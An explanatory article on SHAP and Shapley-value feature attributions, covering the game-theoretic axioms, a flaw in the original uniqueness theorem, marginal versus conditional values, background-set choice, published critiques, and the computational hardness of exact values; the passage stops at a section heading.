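# SHAP and DeepSHAP: Shapley-value attributions for deep networks, autoencoder anomaly detectors and reinforcement learning agents

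## What is a SHAP value?

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining a single output of a machine learning model. The model takes an input made up of features, such as a patient's symptoms, the pixels of an image or the readings of a set of sensors, and returns a number, such as the probability of a disease. SHAP starts from the output the model would give if no features were known, and divides the difference between that and the actual output among the features. Each feature's share is its SHAP value, which can be negative. The SHAP values and the starting output add up exactly to the actual output. A set of shares like this is called a feature attribution.

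Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Its rule for dividing credit comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who published it in 1953 as a way to split winnings among players who cooperate. By October 2025 the SHAP paper had more than 29,000 citations on Google Scholar, according to van Batenburg (2025) in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*. *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, which is critical of the method, ranks it among the most widely used ways of attributing importance to features.

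In a linear model, f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d, feature i adds βᵢxᵢ to the output, so βᵢxᵢ can be treated as its share. As Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, this share implicitly compares the feature with a value of zero, which may have no particular meaning. A deep network or a large collection of decision trees has no single term for each feature, and what one feature does depends on the others, which is why SHAP uses game theory to divide the output among the features.

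A toy model from Lundberg and Lee shows why it is hard to divide a prediction among its inputs. The model computes a sickness score, which is 0 for a patient with no symptoms, 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, and 2 for a patient with both. If a patient has both, removing the fever would raise the score from 2 to 5, so the fever seems to contribute −3. But if a healthy person develops a fever, the score rises from 0 to 5, so the fever seems to contribute +5. The same is true of the cough. The two contributions should add up to 2, but they add up to −6 if each symptom counts as −3 and to 10 if each counts as +5.

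### The Shapley value

In cooperative game theory, a game consists of a set N of n players and a characteristic function v, which assigns a payoff v(S) to every subset S of the players, with v(∅) = 0. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes v(S) as the amount that the coalition S can be sure of winning whatever the other players do. Chen and colleagues give the example of a company, where v(S) is the profit on a day when only the employees in S come to work. The marginal contribution of player i to S is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S).

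Giving each player their marginal contribution to the full group doesn't always work, because these contributions can add up to more than the group earns. *The Shapley Value*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives an example in which the whole group earns 1 and any smaller group earns 0. Every player's marginal contribution is then 1, but there is only 1 to divide among them.

Shapley's solution is to let the players arrive one at a time in a random order, with all orders equally likely. Each player gets whatever his arrival adds, averaged over the orders:

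$$\phi_i(v) = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{r}\left[v(P_i^r \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^r)\right]$$

Here r runs over all n! orders, and P with the indices i and r is the set of players who arrive before i in order r. Many orders have the same set of predecessors. If that set is S, its members could have arrived in |S|! different orders, and the players who come after i can follow in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. Collecting the equal terms gives a sum over the sets S that don't contain i, each with a weight w that depends only on its size s:

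$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \not\ni i} w_{|S|}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big], \qquad w_s = \frac{s!\,(n-s-1)!}{n!}$$

The sum has 2ⁿ⁻¹ terms for each player. With 30 features, that is about 537 million terms per feature, so practical methods estimate the sum.

For the sickness score, the two symptoms can be added in only two orders. If the fever comes first, it adds 5, and the cough then adds 2 − 5 = −3. If the cough comes first, it adds 5 and the fever adds −3. Each symptom's average contribution is therefore (5 − 3)/2 = 1, and the two averages add up to the score of 2.

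In an example Shapley gave in 1967, one trader owns a left glove, two others own a right glove each, and a matched pair sells for a dollar. The two right gloves are like features that carry the same information. The Shapley value gives the left glove's owner 2/3 of a dollar and each right glove's owner 1/6. Under pure competition, the price of a right glove would fall to zero because there are more right gloves than left ones. The Shapley value still credits both right-glove owners because each of them completes the pair in some of the orders in which the traders can join.

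The averaging rule may look like one reasonable compromise among many. What sets it apart is that it follows from a few requirements:

- Efficiency: the payoffs add up to v(N), the earnings of the whole group.
- Symmetry: renaming the players changes nothing, so two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same payoff.
- Dummy player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
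- Additivity: if the players take part in two games, the payoff in the combined game is the sum of the payoffs in each.

Shapley's 1953 version has three axioms, which Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* reproduces, because his first axiom covers both efficiency and the dummy player.

To see why these axioms single out one rule, define a primitive game for each group R of players. The game assigns 1 to every coalition containing all of R and 0 to every other coalition. Players outside R are dummies and get 0. Players inside R are interchangeable, so each must get 1/|R|. Every game is a sum of primitive games multiplied by coefficients c_R, which can be negative. By additivity, player i must therefore get the sum of c_R/|R| over all the groups R that include i.

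Written this way, the sickness score is 5 for the fever, 5 for the cough and −8 for the pair, which add up to 2. The fever's Shapley value is its own 5 plus half of the −8, which is 1 again. Shapley values split every joint effect equally among the features that produce it. This equal split is a convention, and a reader who sees only a value of 1 for the fever can't tell that it is the sum of +5 and −4.

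### Do people divide credit the same way?

Lundberg and Lee used a second game, alongside the sickness score, to seek evidence that Shapley values agree with human intuition. Three men take a quiz and together earn a dollar for each question that the best of them gets right. Their scores are 5, 4 and 0, so the profit is 5 dollars. For any subset of the men, v is the highest score in it.

If the man with 5 correct answers arrives before the man with 4, he adds $5 and the man with 4 adds nothing. In the opposite order, the man with 4 adds $4 and the man with 5 adds $1. Their averages are $3 and $2. The man with no correct answers never adds anything, so he gets $0. We can also get this split without considering arrival orders. Either of the two better players could have earned the first four dollars, so they share those equally, and the best player gets the fifth because only he could have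 earned it.

The experiment ran on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Thirty people divided the sickness score between the symptoms, and 52 people heard the story of the three men and divided the profit. In both cases the most common answer matched the Shapley values, which were 1 and 1 for the symptoms and 3, 2 and 0 for the men. Lundberg and Lee report that people's answers agreed much more strongly with SHAP than with two earlier methods, LIME and DeepLIFT.

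This is weak evidence. Lundberg and Lee show only the most common answer, so readers can't tell whether nearly everyone gave it or only a modest plurality did. Participants were asked to assign credit for a given total, which nearly builds efficiency into the question. The sickness game also doesn't distinguish the Shapley value from much cruder rules, because any rule that treats the symptoms alike and distributes the full 2 assigns 1 to each.

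The profit game is a better test. An equal split would give each man $1.67, and a split in proportion to the scores would give $2.78, $2.22 and $0. People instead settled on $3, $2 and $0, which is some evidence that they reason along Shapley's lines, at least when there are three players and people can see every payoff, as they can't with a trained network.

Reviewer 1 raised a related complaint in the paper's public reviews from NIPS 2017, the conference that accepted it, writing that the case studies "have been chosen to favor SHAP" and describing a case that might not favor it. Consider a filter in an image network that outputs a positive value when part of the image matches some pattern well enough, and zero otherwise. Given white noise, the filter outputs zero, and a person would probably say that no pixel mattered. SHAP may still give positive values to the pixels that happen to resemble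 the pattern and negative values to the rest. The reviewer later wrote that the authors had addressed the concerns, but the published human comparison covers only the two small games.

### Additive feature attribution

A game's characteristic function takes a set of players as its input, while a model takes a list of numbers. To treat a model as a game, Lundberg and Lee use a simplified input z′, a string of M zeros and ones that records which features are present. A mapping h_x then converts z′ into an input the model accepts. For text, a 1 might keep a word's count and a 0 might set it to zero. For an image, each feature might be a patch of neighbouring pixels, and a 0 might replace the patch with an average of the surrounding pixels.

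The explanation is then itself a model, called g, and a very simple one:

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i z'_i$$

Each feature that is present adds its attribution φᵢ to a base value φ₀. Lundberg and Lee call any method whose explanations take this form an additive feature attribution method, and they found that six existing methods fit this definition.

LIME switches features on and off, records how the model's output changes, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to variants close to the original input. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions. DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks, compares the input x with a reference input r that the user picks as typical and uninformative. It then works backwards through the network to assign each feature a part of the difference f(x) − f(r). Layer-wise relevance propagation also works backwards through a network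 and is equivalent to DeepLIFT with every neuron's reference activation fixed at zero.

The remaining three methods already used Shapley's formula. Shapley regression values require training a separate model on every subset of features. Shapley sampling values avoid this retraining by sampling feature orders and filling in absent features with values from the training data. Quantitative Input Influence is a broader framework that includes a nearly identical sampling scheme.

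The equation that the six methods share fixes the form of an explanation but not the numbers φᵢ, so two methods in the class can give quite different attributions for the same output. We need further requirements to choose among them.

### Three properties and a uniqueness theorem

Lundberg and Lee propose three.

Local accuracy means that the base value and the attributions sum to the model's output: f(x) = φ₀ + Σφᵢ, where the sum runs over the features present in x. This is Shapley's efficiency axiom, with φ₀ added because a model can give a non-zero output even when no features are known.

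Missingness requires a feature absent from the input to have an attribution of zero. It is mostly a technicality, and all six methods satisfy it.

Consistency compares two models, f and f′. Write f_x(S) for the output of f when only the features in S are present. If

$$f'_x(S) - f'_x(S\setminus\{i\}) \;\geq\; f_x(S) - f_x(S\setminus\{i\}) \quad\text{for every } S,$$

then feature i's attribution under f′ must be at least as large as under f. In words, if a model changes so that a feature contributes as much as before or more in every context, the feature's attribution must not go down. A method that broke this rule could report that a feature had lost importance after an engineer had made the model rely on it more.

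The central theorem of the 2017 paper is that the Shapley values of the game v(S) = f_x(S) are the only additive feature attribution that satisfies all three properties. (The errata correct a small error in the weights of the theorem's printed formula.) LIME, with its heuristically chosen weights, must therefore violate local accuracy or consistency. Kernel SHAP keeps LIME's regression but uses weights that yield Shapley values.

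The mathematics behind the theorem comes from the economist H. Peyton Young. *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value without Linearity* (Young, 1982) replaced Shapley's additivity and dummy axioms with a single condition, strong monotonicity, from which SHAP's consistency property derives. The journal version, *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games* (Young, 1985), recommends the condition for cases where the game itself changes, as when a company reallocates its costs. Young's theorem says that the Shapley value is the only rule that is efficient, symmetric and strongly monotonic.

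The proof first shows that if a player's marginal contributions are the same in two games, his payoffs must be equal, because strong monotonicity applies in both directions. A player's payoff can therefore depend only on his own marginal contributions. In a game where every coalition earns zero, symmetry and efficiency give everyone zero. A dummy, whose marginal contributions are all zero, therefore gets zero in any game.

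Young then writes an arbitrary game as a symmetric game minus some primitive terms and uses induction on the number of terms. If a player is outside the group R of some term, deleting that term doesn't change his marginal contributions, so his payoff is the same as in a game with one term fewer, where the theorem already holds. The remaining players belong to every group, so they are interchangeable, and by efficiency and symmetry they share the remainder equally.

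That last step requires symmetry, which the 2017 theorem omits. Lundberg and Lee (2016) had listed symmetry as an axiom, alongside efficiency and monotonicity, in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*. In 2017 they dropped it in the mistaken belief that consistency already implied it.

Van Batenburg gives a counterexample that has all three properties but is not the Shapley value. It fixes one order of the features and attributes to each feature its marginal contribution in that order. If the fever always comes first in the sickness score, the fever gets 5 and the cough gets −3. These shares add up to 2, so local accuracy holds. Absent features get zero. Consistency also holds, because each attribution is a single marginal contribution, which cannot fall if none of the marginal contributions fall.

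An online comment, *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information*, goes further and proves that any weighted average of the orders passes the same test. Both the comment and van Batenburg's thesis trace the error to the step of the original proof where Lundberg and Lee swap two features and assume that the features' names make no difference.

The comment illustrates the point with invented numbers for COVID-19 screening. With no information, an analyst estimates a health worker's probability of infection at 0.10. The estimate rises to 0.98 after the analyst learns that the worker has no dry cough, has a fever, and has tested positive on a nasal swab. How much each fact changes the estimate depends on the order in which the analyst learns them.

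| Order of learning | No cough | Fever | Positive swab |
|---|---|---|---|
| cough, fever, swab | −0.05 | +0.10 | +0.83 |
| cough, swab, fever | −0.05 | +0.05 | +0.88 |
| fever, cough, swab | −0.05 | +0.10 | +0.83 |
| fever, swab, cough | −0.01 | +0.10 | +0.79 |
| swab, cough, fever | −0.03 | +0.05 | +0.86 |
| swab, fever, cough | −0.01 | +0.03 | +0.86 |
| Average over all six (Shapley value) | −0.033 | +0.072 | +0.842 |
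| Average over the two with the swab last | −0.05 | +0.10 | +0.83 |

Clinics rarely swab before checking for a fever or cough. An analyst who knows this might give weight only to the orders in which the swab comes last, which would raise the fever's share from 0.072 to 0.10. Both divisions add up to the full 0.88 difference between the starting and final estimates, and both satisfy the three properties as Lundberg and Lee wrote them.

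Van Batenburg restores the symmetry condition and proves a corrected theorem with four conditions: local accuracy, missingness, symmetry and consistency. Symmetry and consistency apply only to features present in the input. Without that restriction, a present feature that behaves just like an absent one would also have to receive an attribution of zero, and local accuracy could fail.

The gap does not affect everyday use of SHAP, because the software weights all feature orderings equally anyway. But it weakens the argument for SHAP, because treating the features equally is the user's choice. A user who knows something about causes or about the cost of each measurement may have a good reason to choose otherwise.

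### Uniqueness depends on v

Even the corrected theorem takes v as given. It specifies how to divide the payoffs once every subset of features has one, but a model does not come with payoffs for subsets. Chen and colleagues title one section "Machine learning models are not coalitional games". To define the payoffs, someone has to decide what the model would output if some of the features were unknown.

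Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's expected output given the values of the features in S, written E[f(z) | z_S]. Strictly, a SHAP value is a Shapley value of this game. The base value is the model's average output. As the features become known one by one, the expected output moves from the base value to the actual output f(x). A feature's SHAP value is the change in expected output when that feature becomes known, averaged over every order. For a linear model with independent features, feature i gets wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), its weight multiplied by its difference from the average, so a feature with an average value gets zero even if its weight is large.

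The choice of v can reverse an explanation. In the sickness game above, "absent" meant that the patient did not have the symptom, so v was 0 for the empty set and each symptom got +1. Suppose instead that "absent" means "unknown", and that half the population has a fever and half has a cough, independently. With nothing known, the expected score is the average of 0, 5, 5 and 2, which is 3. With one symptom known to be present, it is the average of 5 and 2, which is 3.5. With both known to be present, it is 2. Whichever symptom comes first adds 0.5 and the other takes away 1.5, so each symptom gets an average of −0.5 over the two orders.

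With the same model, patient and Shapley formula, the fever's attribution has changed from +1 to −0.5, because the +1 is relative to someone healthy and the −0.5 is relative to the average person. Both answers are correct for their own v. The uniqueness theorem doesn't determine which one to use, because that depends on what the user wants to know.

### Networks, autoencoders and agents

The Shapley formula needs only a number for each input, so it applies to any model. The faster methods for neural networks also make use of the network's internal structure, which consists of layers. A layer takes a list of numbers h, forms weighted sums of them, and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function σ:

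$$h_{\text{next}} = \sigma(Wh + b)$$

Training sets the weights W and the offsets b. σ is often the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A deep network is a chain of many layers. If the last layer produces several numbers, such as one score for each digit in a digit classifier, SHAP explains one of them at a time.

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. An encoder compresses the input into a shorter code, and a decoder rebuilds the input from that code. Because the code is usually smaller than the input, the network learns to rebuild data like its training data and tends to do worse on unusual data. The difference between the input and the rebuilt version is the reconstruction error. Engineers commonly use the size of this error as an anomaly score, because a large error suggests that the input is unusual.

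At each step, a reinforcement learning agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a reward. Training makes it favour actions that bring more reward over time. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. Many agents also have a value function, which estimates the future reward from a state or from an action taken in that state. In deep reinforcement learning, neural networks compute the policy, the value function or both, with the features of the state as their input. Papers on SHAP often use "value function" to mean v(S), the characteristic function of the game, which is unrelated to an agent's estimate of its future reward.

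## What does it mean to leave a feature out of a model?

A trained model needs a value for every input feature. If its inputs are a patient's age, weight and blood pressure, setting the weight to zero doesn't remove it, because the model treats zero as the patient's weight. But the Shapley formula needs a payoff v(S) for every subset S of the features. Shapley regression values get these payoffs by training a separate model on each subset, so the attributions describe those models instead of the one in use. SHAP keeps the trained model, leaves the features in S at their actual values and substitutes other values for the rest. The main versions of SHAP differ in where the substitute values come from.

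### Baseline, marginal and conditional values

Let x be the input to explain, x_S its values for the features in S, and S̄ the set of absent features. The baseline version takes the absent values from a single reference input b, the baseline:

$$v_b(S) = f(x_S,\, b_{\bar S})$$

This is simple to compute, but the choice of baseline b can be arbitrary. Chen and colleagues give the example of a linear model that uses height, weight and gender, with a baseline of all zeros. If the data use 0 for male, a man's gender gets an attribution of 0. If the data use 1 for male, his gender gets −10, although the two models make the same prediction for him. A baseline of average values removes the discrepancy, but that baseline represents someone half male and half female.

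The marginal version replaces the single baseline with a background set B, usually a sample of the training data, and averages the model's output over it:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\right] \approx \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B} f(x_S,\, b_{\bar S})$$

Each term in the sum is the payoff v_b(S) for one baseline. The Shapley formula only subtracts payoffs and adds them up with fixed weights, so averaging the payoffs first gives the same result as averaging the attributions afterwards:

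$$\phi_i^{\text{marg}} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\phi_i^{\,b}$$

In the sickness score example, half the population had a fever and half had a cough, independently, and the fever of a patient with both symptoms got −0.5. That value is the average over comparisons with four equally common kinds of people. Compared with a healthy person, the fever gets +1. Compared with someone who has only a cough, it gets −3, because adding a fever lowers the score from 5 to 2. Compared with each of the two kinds of people who also have a fever, it gets 0.

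All the absent values in one term come from the same row of the background set, which keeps the links among them and breaks only their link to the present features. Quantitative Input Influence draws each absent feature separately, so it also breaks the links among the absent features. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that this matters even for two binary features that are always equal, with both 0 or both 1 equally likely. If the model multiplies them, its average output is 0.5 when both values come from the same row but 0.25 when they are drawn separately. For the input (1, 1), the attributions therefore add up to 0.5 with same-row draws and 0.75 with separate draws.

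The conditional version draws the absent features from their distribution given the present ones:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\right]$$

If a person's weight is present and their body mass index (BMI) is absent, the conditional version uses only BMIs plausible at that weight, while the marginal version uses every BMI in the background set.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values using a conditional expectation. Because this is hard to compute, they assumed that the features are independent and approximated it with the marginal expectation. If the model is also linear, they suggested using a single baseline of average values. Kernel SHAP and DeepSHAP, the approximation for neural networks, use the marginal version, so a paper can quote the conditional definition of a SHAP value but report marginal values. As Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive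 Feature Attribution*, the two versions agree if the features are independent but generally differ otherwise.

### Credit for an unused feature

Suppose a model has two inputs but returns only the first, so f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. Both features follow a standard normal distribution, with a correlation of 0.9, and the input is (1, 1). The expected value of X₁ given X₂ = x₂ is then 0.9x₂, which gives the following payoffs.

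| Features present | Marginal v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.9 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 1 |

In the marginal game, x₁ adds 1 in either order and x₂ adds nothing, so the attributions are 1 and 0. In the conditional game, x₁ adds 1 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes second, which averages to 0.55. The second feature adds 0.9 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, which averages to 0.45. It gets almost half the credit even though the model never uses it. With a correlation of ρ, the split is 1 − ρ/2 and ρ/2, so it approaches an even split as the features become copies of each other.

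Conditional Shapley values can also credit unused features when a model is trained on real data. Sundararajan and Najmi used Lasso, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero, to train a linear model on the records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features: BMI, blood pressure and one blood serum measurement. The other seven still received non-zero conditional Shapley values, while their baseline Shapley values were all zero.

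This is consistent with Shapley's axiom that a player who adds nothing gets nothing. The axiom applies to the game v, and in the conditional game x₂ adds something, because knowing x₂ tells us a lot about x₁. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that, because v can be chosen in many ways, the uniqueness theorem gives no reason to prefer one attribution over another. They propose stating the axioms for the model f instead, and prove that baseline Shapley values are then the only method that satisfies a somewhat longer list of axioms.

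Even this doesn't single out one method. Replacing one axiom on their list with another makes integrated gradients the unique answer, a method that adds up the model's slope along a straight line from the baseline to the input. For the model (x₁ + x₂)³, the input (5, 1) and a baseline of zeros, baseline Shapley values split the output of 216 into 170 and 46, while integrated gradients split it into 180 and 36. The axiom that leads to integrated gradients requires credit in proportion to the feature values, here 5 to 1. The axiom it replaces requires that, if a model's output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature must not lower its attribution.

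### The causal case for marginal values

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the conditional definition was a mistake and that the quantity Lundberg and Lee used to approximate it is the right one. They start from the distinction in causal theory between observing a variable's value and setting it. If we observe that a person is heavy, we should revise our guess about the person's BMI, but if we overwrite the weight in a computer file, the BMI in the file doesn't change.

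Janzing and colleagues say that an explanation of a model concerns changes to the numbers that enter the algorithm. Those numbers cause its output, whatever the causal relations between real features such as weight and BMI. Setting the inputs in S to x_S leaves the other inputs with their usual joint distribution, so the expected output is exactly the marginal v(S). This requires no causal knowledge about the real features, only that the inputs determine the output. Janzing and colleagues wrote partly to stop other researchers from "improving" SHAP with better estimates of the conditional expectation.

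Their experiments add little to the argument. They used linear models and measured how far each version's values were from the "true" attribution, αᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]), where αᵢ is the feature's coefficient. Marginal values were closer on both simulated data and smartphone sensor data. But for a linear model that formula is the marginal Shapley value, so any error in the marginal results comes only from sampling. Someone who thinks credit should be split among correlated features would not accept the formula as the true attribution.

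### Unrealistic inputs

The marginal version, however, can create inputs that could never occur, because it combines some values from one input with the rest from another. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes a model with three features, the third of which is the product of the other two. If we keep the first two and draw the third from another row, it will almost certainly not equal their product. Training did not determine what the model should output for such an input, but the output still affects the attribution.

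In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020), Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues tested how much harm this does. The data manifold is the region of input space where real data lie. The test used 10,000 synthetic points with 20 features each. In a normal point, all 20 features are noisy readings of the same hidden value, which is 0 or 1. In the outliers, which make up 1% of the data, the first five features are readings of the opposite value. An isolation forest, an outlier detector built from decision trees, classified every point correctly. A good explanation of an outlier should therefore give its five largest attributions to the first five features.

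Marginal values failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when there was very little noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional values failed far less often. Marginal values fail because a mixture of two normal points, one with a hidden value of 0 and one with a hidden value of 1, is itself an outlier, so the calculation compares the original outlier with artificial outliers it created. This is strong evidence against marginal values for a detector that looks for broken correlations. But the conditional values had an advantage, because Frye and colleagues had defined the data's distribution and could sample from it directly.

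With real data, the user has to estimate the distribution separately for each subset of present features. The simplest method averages the model's output over the training rows that match the present values, but few rows exactly match a continuous value such as a height of 5.879 feet. If each of an input's values is unique, fixing any one of them leaves only the input itself. The first feature in each order then gets all the credit, so averaging over the orders gives every feature the same attribution. Sundararajan and Najmi report that a tiny amount of noise in the diabetes data is enough to cause this. Accepting near matches helps, but the user must then choose how close a match has to be.

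Frye and colleagues instead trained neural networks to estimate the missing information, and work on such estimates continues. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses models already trained on many tables, and *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) develops a statistical estimator.

The two sides also worry about opposite errors in judging fairness. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, then adjusted it with a penalty for depending on sex. The adjusted model made the same predictions as the original on 98.5% of the data. The marginal value of sex, averaged over the data, fell to zero, while the conditional values hardly changed. Frye and colleagues see this as hidden bias, since the model treats almost everyone as it did before. Sundararajan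 and Najmi worry that an auditor will see a conditional value for a protected feature and wrongly conclude that the model uses it. Both concerns are legitimate. An auditor needs the marginal value to learn whether sex enters the calculation and the conditional value to learn whether the predictions carry information about sex.

### Kumar and colleagues' critique

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between marginal and conditional values a catch-22, because marginal values depend on how the model behaves on inputs that don't occur, and conditional values require a second model of how the features are related. They add that conditional values also depend on which features the analyst lists.

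Suppose a model has two independent features, A and B, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and outputs 1 only if both are 1. The average output is 0.25, so for the input (1, 1) there is 0.75 to divide, and A and B get 0.375 each. Adding a third column, C, that is an exact copy of B leaves the predictions unchanged, but the conditional Shapley values become 0.417 for A and 0.167 each for B and C. B loses more than half of its credit, and B and C together get less than B had alone. If B were a protected characteristic and C a seemingly neutral substitute for it, audits with and without C would give different figures for effectively the same model.

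One proposed solution uses causal knowledge. If B causes C, we can average only over orders in which B comes before C. In the example, C then gets nothing, B gets the 0.333 that the two had shared, and A keeps its 0.417. These are called asymmetric Shapley values because they give up the symmetry axiom. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) applies them to genetic data. Kumar and colleagues consider it a serious limitation that the answer depends on how much the analyst knows about causes.

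Other parts of the critique apply to both versions. Suppose a model multiplies several independent features, each with an average of zero. Every subset except the full one then has an expected output of zero, so the features get equal shares of the output whatever their values. With two features and an input of (10, 0.1), the output is 1 and each feature gets 0.5. Adding 1 to the first feature would raise the output by 0.1, while adding 1 to the second would raise it by 10. The equal split is defensible because setting either feature to its average would bring the output to zero, but a reader can't use it to decide which feature to change.

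Kumar and colleagues make the same point with a single feature. Let the score be f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x follows a standard normal distribution. The average score is 0, and a person with x = 1 scores 2, so x gets an attribution of +2. Any change to x would lower this person's score, because 2 is the maximum, but they might conclude from the positive attribution that a higher x would raise it.

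Kumar and colleagues also compare Shapley values with what people seem to want from explanations. People usually ask why one thing happened rather than some specific alternative. SHAP can explain why the output is f(x) rather than the average output, but no real case may have that average output, and nobody may have expected it. They cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP's output represented, yet used it to judge whether a model was ready for deployment. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the framework is ill-suited as a general measure of feature importance, though it may help in narrow settings where its meaning is clear.

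### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) reply in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that marginal and conditional Shapley values answer different questions. They call marginal values true to the model because these give credit only to inputs the model uses, and conditional values true to the data because these spread credit over features that carry the same information.

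For the first case, they took loan records from LendingClub, an online lender, and trained a logistic regression to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by their Shapley values, then replaced up to ten of them, one at a time, with their averages. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was close to inevitable, because setting a feature to its average in a logistic regression changes the log odds of default by exactly the feature's marginal value. The test does show that, at least in a linear model, marginal values are good for predicting the effect of changing an input.

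The second case, on scientific discovery, used measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The researchers trained a Lasso model, which tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the others. Ranking the genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values, because a causal gene that the model left out could still get credit through genes correlated with it. However, marginal values worked about as well after the researchers switched to Elastic Net, a training method that spreads its coefficients over correlated genes. This took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours. A user who wants correlated features to share credit can therefore sometimes change the model instead of the explanation.

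The distinction resolves the catch-22 fairly well, because neither version needs to be right for every purpose. It doesn't address the problem in Kumar and colleagues' product and curve examples, where marginal and conditional values are identical because the product's features are independent and the curve has only one feature. An analyst who chooses to be true to the model still has to feed it unrealistic inputs, and one who chooses to be true to the data still has to estimate the conditional distributions.

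Researchers were still using both versions in 2026. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) adopts the model-or-data distinction and compares both versions in a fairness test on US census data. According to *DynSHAP* (2026), which explains predictions of survival over time, marginal values show what the model would predict after an intervention on a feature, while conditional values show what it would predict for a realistic case with that feature's value. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* calls the conditional version standard, although Kernel SHAP uses the marginal one. Sarpong and Commey argue in their survey that every feature attribution depends on assumptions. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting these assumptions, which would at least let readers see which version a paper used.

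### The background set fixes the question

The marginal version still requires a choice of background set. In *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022) show the difference this choice makes by explaining a neural network's prediction for a 74-year-old man. The network was trained on a US health survey to predict whether a person will die within 15 years.

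When the background set was drawn from everyone in the survey, his age and gender received much of the credit, because many of the people in it were younger than him or female. The researchers then replaced the background set with older men. His gender now received no credit, his age received less, and his physical activity received much more.

The model, the man and the prediction were the same in both explanations, and only the baselines changed. Every baseline in the second set is male, so swapping the man's gender for a baseline's changes nothing, and his gender gets zero in every term of the average. This zero doesn't mean that the model ignores gender. The base value also changes, from the average prediction for the whole population to the average for older men, so the attributions add up to a different total. The first explanation shows why his risk differs from that of people in general,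 and the second shows why it differs from that of other men of about his age, which a doctor would probably find more useful.

To choose such groups automatically, Chen, Lundberg and Lee sorted the survey's participants into eight clusters by age and gender, then used the cluster closest to the person as the baselines. They recommend clustering on features that matter but that people can't change. Using baselines that resemble the person also makes unrealistic combinations of features less likely. In a test on older men, they replaced the most important features with older men's averages and measured how the predictions changed. Attributions based on the matching cluster identified the influential features better than those based on the whole population. Because the replacement values also came from older men, the test shows that these attributions work for comparing a person with similar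 people, but not that this is the right comparison to make.

A background set can also be too small to represent the absence of a feature. In the same paper, the researchers explained an image classifier's outputs using a single all-black image as the background set. Black pixels got almost no credit, even where they formed an important part of the object, because they matched the background image. When the researchers used 1,000 random training images instead, dark pixels got a large share of the credit.

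Sometimes a single baseline is still what the user needs. Sundararajan and Najmi consider a bank that has refused an applicant a loan. If the baseline has the applicant's age but a different level of education, age gets an attribution of zero and the explanation covers only things the applicant could change. Unless the applicant knows how the bank chose the baseline, the zero will look like evidence that age played no part in the decision.

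## How are SHAP values computed without trying every subset?

Every extra feature doubles the number of subsets. A model with 20 features has about a million, and one with 64 has more than 10¹⁹. If the background set has 100 rows, each subset takes 100 runs of the model.

There is probably no fast algorithm that computes exact SHAP values for every neural network. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that this problem is #P-hard ("sharp-P hard") for general neural networks. The class #P consists of counting problems, such as how many settings of 64 yes-or-no variables make a logical formula true. The better-known class NP includes the question of whether any setting does. A fast algorithm for a #P-hard problem would give a fast algorithm for every problem in #P. Nobody knows of such an algorithm, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

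Exact SHAP values can be used to count the settings that make a logical formula true. Suppose a network takes 64 binary features and returns 1 if they make the formula true and 0 otherwise, and suppose that absent features are equally likely to be 0 or 1. The SHAP values for an input x add up to f(x) minus the average output. One run of the network gives f(x), so anyone who could compute the SHAP values quickly could also quickly work out the average output. Multiplying that average by 2⁶⁴ gives the number of settings that make the formula true. If absent features are instead filled in from a small background set, the average output is easy to compute, but the sum over subsets remains.

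This kind of hardness concerns the worst case, and SHAP values can be much easier to compute for particular models. Exact values can be computed quickly for linear models, directly from their coefficients, and for collections of decision trees, using an algorithm called TreeSHAP. For neural networks, people nearly always use estimates.

### Sampling orders

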